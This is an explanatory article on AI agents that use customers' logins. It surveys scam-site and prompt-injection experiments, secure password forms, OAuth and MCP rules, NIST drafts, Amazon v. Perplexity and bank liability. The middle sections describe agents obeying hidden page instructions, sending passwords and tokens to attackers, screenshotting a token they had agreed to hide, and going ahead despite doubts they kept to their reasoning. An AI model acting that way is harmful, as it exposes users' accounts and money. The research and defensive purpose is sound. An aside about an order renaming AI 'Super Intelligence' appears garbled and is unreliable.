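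ChatGPT Work relies on its review model instead. A review model can assess a site for which the customer has no saved login, but its judgment can be wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the model approves a fake page or blocks a genuine one.

The closest evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Wu and colleagues replaced the user's task with a question about whether the website was legitimate or a scam. The models recognized 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. Depending on the model, they mistook between 0% and 9% of the 53 legitimate sites for scams. This supports OpenAI's decision to use a separate model, because a reviewer can concentrate on the site instead of on downloading a bill. But the scam sites displayed signs of fraud, so the models may do worse on an accurate copy of a login page.

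Browser warnings are a weak fallback. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing, a service that browsers use to block dangerous sites, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took an average of 4.5 days to do so. The customer therefore still needs to read the address that ChatGPT displays above the form.

### Imitations of the agent's own form

A secure form keeps the password away from the model, but it also gets customers used to typing passwords when an agent asks. A criminal could email a customer, claiming that Claude Duet needs the electricity password again and linking to a form that looks like Duet's. No safeguard on the model would help, because the agent isn't involved.

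Anthropic therefore warns that any password request claiming to come from Duet is fraudulent if it arrives by email, by text message or on a website other than claude.ai, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic also says that genuine requests appear only during a sign-in the user started, which is harder to apply to a background task. If a session expires overnight, the customer may not know whether a request the next morning meets that condition.

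The safest habit is to ignore the link, open the Claude app directly and look for a request there. A password manager that asks for a fingerprint has an advantage because the customer never gets used to typing the password. Anthropic has not said how often customers fall for imitations.

### Planted instructions that ask for a secret

An agent can disclose a secret without visiting a fake login page. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes tests in which attackers planted instructions for agents to disclose personal data they had seen during banking tasks. In every model tested, attacks obtained passwords less often than they succeeded overall, but passwords leaked notably more often when an attack targeted them together with other sensitive data. Attacks on GPT-4o worked best during tasks involving account information or authentication,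 when an agent is most likely to have a credential in its context. The models are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

The mock website where an agent gave away a password, an API key and a GitHub token was part of a wider set of tests by Okta. The team wanted to find out under what conditions agents would reveal credentials, according to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, browse the web and, with the right setting, run commands on the user's computer. They ran it with different models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small uncensored model dolphin-mistral:7b.

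The uncensored model caused the leak on the website while filling in an inquiry form for a fictitious pie business. The result shows that some models handle secrets carelessly, but it is little evidence of how well they resist deception.

In two tests with Claude models, the attacker controlled the Telegram account through which the user instructed the agent. The agent also had access to passwords stored on the user's Mac. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent sent the attacker a Wi-Fi password because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for that kind of access. With Sonnet 4.6, the agent agreed that showing a token in the chat would be unsafe and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. After a reset erased its record of doing so, it sent the attacker a screenshot that included the token.

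In another test, an agent supplied a refresh token for a Gmail account on request, then warned that the token was now exposed and that the user should revoke it. Claude models also refused some requests. One acknowledged that it had working credentials in its context but refused to write code that would expose them.

Daly and co-author Jeremy Kirk report these as individual demonstrations and give no success rates. The Telegram tests also differ from an attack through a deceptive web page, because the attacker's messages arrived in the channel where the agent expected messages from its user. A confirmation request sent to the same chat would have reached the attacker. An approval prompt that requires the user's fingerprint would be safer.

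Okta sells software for managing AI agents' access, promotes it in the article, and concludes that companies like itself are well placed to solve the problem. Its main practical advice is still sound, because an agent can't expose secrets that were never in its context.

Some protections limit where an agent can send data. A planted instruction may tell the agent to open a web address that contains a secret, which the attacker can read in the website's logs. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. An address containing the user's password would not be in the index, so ChatGPT would look for another source or warn the user before opening it.

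OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted websites, partly because a trusted site can redirect the browser to an untrusted one. The company says its own check doesn't establish that a page is trustworthy. A fake login page could be in the index like any other public page. The check also covers only the address the agent opens, not what the agent types into a form there.

### Why a written rule is weaker than a missing password

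A developer could tell the model, "Never reveal the password." The model receives that rule as text, in the same context as the text of a hostile page. It usually follows the rule when the two conflict, but an attacker can word the page to present the disclosure as something the rule doesn't cover, such as a routine account check.

Ahmed and colleagues tested such a rule in the inbox test by telling the models to enter account data only on the service's exact official domain. Compared with no guidance, the rule reduced the leak rate from 59.4% to 21.9% for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, but only from 19.8% to 15.6% for GPT-5-mini. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 0% to 3.1%, about one scenario in 32, which may be chance. Weaker advice to "act safely" made little difference when the user had asked the agent to sign in. GPT-5-mini leaked details in 70.3% of cases with the advice and 71.9%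 without it.

Instructions can still be worth adding. In Wu and colleagues' test with three models, one sentence warning that some websites may be scams reduced the scam success rate by 24 percentage points and the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 3 points. In CredLeakBench, caution sometimes prevented far more legitimate tasks from being completed. When users asked GPT-5-mini to verify the site first, its leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but the share of genuine sign-ins it failed to complete rose from 0% to 46.9%.

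A low failure rate also gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If a model breaks the rule in 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 64 times has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of this with seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original planted instructions succeeded on at most 4% of the tasks. The researchers then revised the instructions in response to each agent's behavior, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five. A criminal with one hidden paragraph on a web page will rarely get that much feedback, so these rates are closer to a worst case. The increase shows that a test with a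 fixed set of attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is.

If the password was never in the context, all 64 attempts to make the model reveal it fail because the model doesn't have it. The attacker would have to deceive or break into the software that holds the password, which does not take instructions from web pages. This protects only that password, not other secrets in the pages and emails that the agent reads.

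A check also has to be able to block the action it is meant to prevent. Ahmed and colleagues gave the models a tool that compared addresses, but let them decide whether to use it and whether to act on the result. Llama still leaked details in 62.5% of the false cases and Qwen in 39.1%. If the tool had kept the password off the page whenever the addresses didn't match, a model that ignored the result could not have submitted the password.

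### When the account is already open

Once the agent has signed in, hiding the password no longer protects the account. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser company, against Perplexity's Comet browser. The user asked Comet to summarize a web page that contained instructions invisible to the user. Comet followed the instructions and went to other sites, where it retrieved one-time codes from email and opened banking portals. The paper gives no success rate, and Comet may have changed since, but the demonstration shows how a single page can lead an agent into every account open in the same browser.

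The model's own judgment matters most at this stage, and models differ widely. *BrowseSafe++* found that adapted attacks requiring the agent to change something in an application succeeded in 7.9% of cases against Sonnet 5, 28.5% against GPT-5.5 and 83.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer succeeded more often against the same models, in 40.6%, 81.4% and 96.9% of cases, and a confirmation prompt would not stop them. A false answer could still harm the electricity customer, for instance if the agent reported the wrong bank account for paying the bill.

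An agent also has to act on the risks it notices. In 45% of the cases in which a ScamWorld site deceived an agent, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually justified it by citing the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. An agent could similarly decide that "download my bill" covers a small charge required to get the file.

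Software that monitors only what the agent tells the user would miss many of these cases. Among the deceived agents that raised a concern and wrote a message with the final action, most mentioned the concern only in their reasoning. A harness that stops every payment for confirmation doesn't depend on the agent mentioning its doubts. Duet's action check runs outside the model for a similar reason, though Anthropic has published no error rate for it.

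Confirmations work only for actions that the harness recognizes as consequential, so a separate browser profile for the agent is still worthwhile. Comet did not need access to email or a bank account to summarize a page. If it had not been signed in to either, the hidden instructions could not have reached the codes or the banking portals.

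## What do standards, websites and banks say about agents that use a customer's login?

Software that signs in with someone else's password is older than AI agents. Budgeting apps, for example, used to ask customers for their bank passwords to collect their transactions. Standards bodies, websites and courts have dealt with the practice for years, and many of the rules that now affect agents began as responses to it.

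### Why OAuth uses a token instead of the password

OAuth lets an application use part of an account without learning the password. If the electricity supplier supported it, the agent would get access like this:

1. The agent's software opens the supplier's own sign-in page in the customer's browser and states what access it wants, such as reading bills.
2. The customer signs in on that page and agrees. Only the supplier receives the password.
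3. The supplier sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token. It also presents a secret value that it created at the start, so a thief who copied the code couldn't use it.
5. The software sends the token with each request, and the supplier checks whether the token covers that request.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends limiting each token to the least access the application needs, and to particular services and actions. A service must refuse any request outside those limits. A password has no such limits, and the customer can't withdraw it from one application without changing it for every application that uses it.

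An older form of OAuth let an application ask the user for a username and password and exchange them for a token. RFC 9700, the IETF guidance that also covers refresh-token rotation, states that this method "MUST NOT be used". In IETF standards, "MUST NOT" in capitals is an absolute ban, while "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions for good reason.

Lodderstedt and colleagues give several reasons for the ban. Even if the application is trustworthy, the password can leak from more places, and users get used to typing passwords outside the real sign-in page. The method also doesn't suit two-factor authentication, and it may be impossible to use with passkeys, which usually work only on the website they belong to.

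The ban applies to developers who build OAuth into their applications and to the services that issue the tokens. It doesn't cover an agent that types a password into an ordinary login form, because that login doesn't use OAuth. But the reasons for the ban also apply to agents. Following Anthropic's advice to put a password in the prompt creates the extra copies of the password that the IETF wanted to avoid. The secure forms in ChatGPT Work and Claude Duet keep the password out of the model's context, but customers still type it somewhere other than the supplier's page.

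The companies reasonably answer that the supplier offers no tokens. Without a form or a password manager, the customer would have to sign in personally every time.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used way to connect agents to outside services. The agent's application, called the client, exchanges messages with a program called a server, which offers tools such as a search through a customer's bills. During a task, a server may request more information from the user, which MCP calls elicitation.

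The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (version of July 28, 2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the client displays a form and passes the answers to the server. In URL mode, the user opens a web page and enters the information there, and the client receives only confirmation that the user agreed to open the page.

The central rule is that servers "MUST NOT use form mode" to ask for sensitive information. Payment credentials, passwords, access tokens and API keys all count as sensitive. The specification doesn't list one-time codes, but they fit its definition of sensitive information as secrets that grant access or authorize transactions. For these requests, servers "MUST" use URL mode. They must not put a credential in the web address. They also must not send a link that opens a protected page already signed in, because a hostile client could use it to impersonate the user.

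Clients must make clear which server sent the request, let the user decline, and show the destination's domain before opening the page. They must not load the page in advance.

In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) forbade servers to request any sensitive information through elicitation. This left servers that needed an API key with no approved way to collect it, so the developers added URL mode in November 2025. The proposal for URL mode also mentions payments and sign-ins to other companies' services. URL mode lets servers obtain secrets while keeping them out of the client and the model's context.

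These rules restrict only what a server may request, and no server had asked for the password when the electricity customer typed "Heron&42" into the chat, so they wouldn't have helped. They also don't cover a model that writes "What is your password?" in a reply, because that isn't an elicitation. Nor do they cover a browser agent at the supplier's login page, because the page is an ordinary website and doesn't send its form through MCP. A dishonest server could ignore the ban, and the customer would then have to notice the odd request and decline it.

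Agent Client Protocol, a similar specification for connecting programming agents to code editors, places the duty on the agent, which must not use forms to request passwords, recovery codes or other secrets. It also requires agents to use a web page for sensitive interactions. This is closer to what the electricity customer needs, but few people use a programming agent to fetch their bills.

In the pattern MCP describes, the server stores a credential under the user's identity and uses it for later requests. The server must never pass the credential to the client, which protects it. But MCP doesn't require the server to delete the credential after one task, so the server can reuse it when a customer who approved one download might not expect that.

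### A retry limit, but for missing permissions

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a separate part of the specification, explains how a client gets a token for an MCP server. Supporting authorization is optional, but servers reached over the web that do support it should follow the OAuth procedure. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the client should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning settings that other code on the computer may be able to read.

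MCP's nearest equivalent to a rule on repeated logins covers requests refused because a token lacks a permission. Suppose the customer's token allows the agent to read bills, but the agent tries to change the billing address. The server refuses with a 403 error that names the missing permission. The client should then ask for a token with that permission, which normally sends the customer to the sign-in page, and retry the request "no more than a few times". After that, it should treat the failure as permanent. Clients should also track these attempts to avoid repeating the same failure.

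The limit is useful but loose, because the specification doesn't define "a few" and only recommends ("SHOULD") setting retry limits in general. It applies to a token with too little permission, not a rejected password, so a developer can't cite it as a ban on trying the password "Heron&42" twice. But as in the rule on retries, each new attempt follows a new authorization.

Permissions can also build up under this procedure, because a client that asks for a new permission includes those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it needs for other work. After a customer approves a one-time change of address, the agent may therefore have a token that can read bills and change addresses until the token expires or the customer revokes it.

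### NIST's drafts and OWASP's list of risks

NIST has finished its general guidelines on digital identity, but its work on agents is at an early stage. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) consists largely of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how organizations should issue and revoke an agent's keys, and whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task. NIST also asks how to identify agents "in an enterprise architecture", so even good answers may not suit someone who uses an agent for personal accounts, such as an electricity account.

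NIST (2026) opened the paper for public comment until April 2 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a conference talk. By mid-November, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was still inviting more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. An executive order of September 29 requires US agencies to use "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". The comments are meant to help NIST decide what the project should be, so developers don't yet have a NIST standard for agents to follow.

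A second NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, is at a similar point. It will adapt NIST's catalog of security controls to different AI systems, and its five proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents. The detailed outline that NIST released for comment in January covers predictive AI, not agents.

NIST's clearest statement on shared passwords is in a blog post, *Back to the Future*, in which Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", including sharing with agents. Their main concern is accountability. If an agent signs in as the customer, a company's records show only the customer, so nobody can later use them to prove whether the customer or the agent ended a contract. Fisher and Galluzzo would rather give each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person it works for.

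Even if the agent uses a password manager, the supplier still can't tell the agent from the customer. The customer's own log of the agent's sign-ins could help in a dispute, but the supplier may not accept it as proof.

Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that consumer accounts are a harder problem than company systems, because a business has little control over the agents its customers choose. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkey standards, is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is also at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords until a safe method is also easy to use.

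Like Anthropic, they warn that too many approval prompts teach people to approve without thinking. They also point out that an agent could use MCP's elicitation to obtain a user's password. They say MCP warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, which fits the June 2025 rule better than the current one. The current rule bans using forms to request such information but allows sending users to a web page to enter it. The post is nonbinding advice from two specialists.

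OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists identity and privilege abuse as a main risk and recommends short-lived permissions limited to a task. That supports the rule against reuse, but the list is guidance for developers and isn't legally binding.

### Terms that forbid the login

An electricity customer may break the supplier's rules by letting an agent log in, even if the customer trusts the agent. Many websites restrict access in their terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. Some forbid customers to share a password, some forbid automated access, and Facebook has long forbidden both.

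A ban on sharing passwords in a site's terms plainly covers a password typed into an agent's chat. It may not cover a password manager that fills in the login page while the model can't see it, since the agent never receives the password. A ban on automated access would probably cover the agent either way, because software does the clicking. The usual penalty for breaking terms is losing the account, which would be serious for a customer who only wanted a bill.

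Law firms now advise websites to be more explicit about agents. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) recommends that retailers name automated agents in their terms, keep records of their objections, and improve the technology that detects agents. More websites will therefore probably ban agents explicitly, though others may want the business that agents bring.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

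A website can also object to the company behind the agent. The main US precedent is Facebook v. Power Ventures, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures entered Facebook accounts with logins that users had willingly given it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held Facebook could withdraw Power's access anyway. The court found that Power violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, by continuing after a written demand to stop.

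Amazon tried to use the same law against Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it didn't allow Perplexity's AI products in the store. Amazon also complained that private account information passed through Perplexity's servers and that Comet's requests looked like those of an ordinary browser. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short label, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the assistant and let Amazon block it.

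Perplexity describes Amazon's lawsuit as an attempt to keep customers from using an assistant that doesn't look at advertising, according to "Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools" in *The Indian Express*. Amazon may be concerned about security and also want to show customers advertisements.

A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site while the case continued. The order never took effect, according to Mondaq, because higher-court stays suspended it during the appeal. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit canceled the order. The judges concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under the CFAA and a similar California law.

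The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Comet runs on the customer's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers return instructions for the customer's browser to carry out, and never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Mondaq reports that the court also treated the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

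An agent in a cloud browser may be in a weaker legal position. ChatGPT Work and Claude Duet connect to the website from the company's computers rather than the customer's, which looks more like the company entering the site itself. A court could still decide that the user is acting, since the user gave the instruction, but the August ruling doesn't settle this. 1Password for Claude is closer to the arrangement the court considered because it works in the customer's own browser.

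On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left in place its ruling vacating the injunction against Perplexity's AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case has gone back to the district court. The ruling decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a preliminary injunction, so Amazon could still produce new evidence. It can also rely on its terms of service, because the court left contract claims open. The Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

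The decision has a drawback for customers. If the agent is only a tool and the customer is the one who enters the account, the customer may also be responsible for what the agent does there.

### Who bears the loss at a bank

That question matters most when the account holds money. Suppose a customer gives an agent a bank login to pay a $120 electricity bill, and the agent pays $1,200 to the wrong account.

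In the US, Regulation E limits a customer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers from consumer accounts. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen login within two business days of discovering the loss, and $500 if they report it later. If they don't report an unauthorized transfer on a statement for more than 60 days, there may be no limit. The customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits.

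However, a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the login to the person who made the transfer. The regulation's official commentary uses the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

The regulation doesn't mention AI agents, so how it applies to them is open to argument. One could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the login, in which case the customer bears the $1,200 loss. Or one could treat the agent as the customer's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under a different law, in which case the customer made the transfer. Either way, the bank would probably owe nothing. The customer might have a claim against the company, depending on its terms.

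If a thief steals the password from the agent's trace, the ordinary limits on the customer's liability should apply, because the customer never gave the thief the login. The hardest case is when a criminal plants instructions on a web page that make the agent send money. The customer can argue that this was fraud, and the bank can argue that the customer chose the software that made the payment and gave it the login.

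The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require customers to take all reasonable steps to keep their security details safe. A customer normally pays no more than £35 for an unauthorized payment after a theft, but can bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, interprets gross negligence as a very significant degree of carelessness. Typing a bank password into a chat might count as gross negligence if the bank had warned against it, while approving a login through a password manager seems less likely to.

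Under the UK regulations, a bank's record of a correct login also doesn't necessarily prove by itself that the customer authorized a payment. This helps a customer whose agent acted on a criminal's instructions, but a court or ombudsman would still have to weigh the customer's choice to give the agent access.

In the UK, banks must let authorized firms read account data or start payments with the customer's consent. An agent can do these tasks more safely through such a firm because it doesn't need the customer's password. Where this isn't possible, customers would do better to let the agent prepare a payment but sign in and make it themselves. If an agent already has a bank login, the customer should change the password and tell the bank as soon as they want the access to end, because under US Regulation E that notice can determine who pays for a later transfer.

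### How the guidance compares with the four rules

Most of these sources support keeping passwords away from the agent, and several support limiting its access. They are much less helpful on retries. AWS's advice not to retry after an authentication error comes closest to the rule, but it is voluntary and doesn't cover a consumer's locked account.

In the table, "leaves out" means that a source has no rule on the point for agents that use a customer's login.

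| Source and status | Ask before use | Do not log or repeat | Do not reuse beyond the task | Do not retry automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9700, final | Supports: the user authorizes access | Supports: applications must not collect passwords for OAuth | Partly: limits what a token permits | Indirectly: a repeated refresh token can end access |
| MCP on elicitation, current version | Supports: consent before opening a page | Supports: secrets must not pass through the client | Contradicts in part: the server may store a credential for later | Partly: recommends controls for the user to retry by hand |
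| MCP on authorization, current version | Supports: the user authorizes access | Supports: no tokens in web addresses | Contradicts in part: new permissions add to old ones | Partly: limits retries after a missing permission |
| NIST's blog post, advice | Partly: warns against asking too often | Supports: warns about keys left in logs | Supports: short-lived, narrow access | Leaves out |
| OpenAI's developer guidance | Supports | Supports | Partly: approval covers a specific use | Leaves out |
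| Anthropic's computer use documentation | Supports for consequential actions | Contradicts: password in the prompt | Leaves out | Contradicts in part: a sample prompt to "try again" |
| AWS on agent recovery, advice | Partly: human review when retries run out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Supports: no retry after an authentication error |
| Regulation E, US law | Leaves out | Leaves out | Partly: the customer can end permission by telling the bank | Leaves out |
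| Payment Services Regulations, UK law | Partly: payments need the customer's consent | Supports: reasonable steps to keep security details safe | Leaves out | Leaves out |
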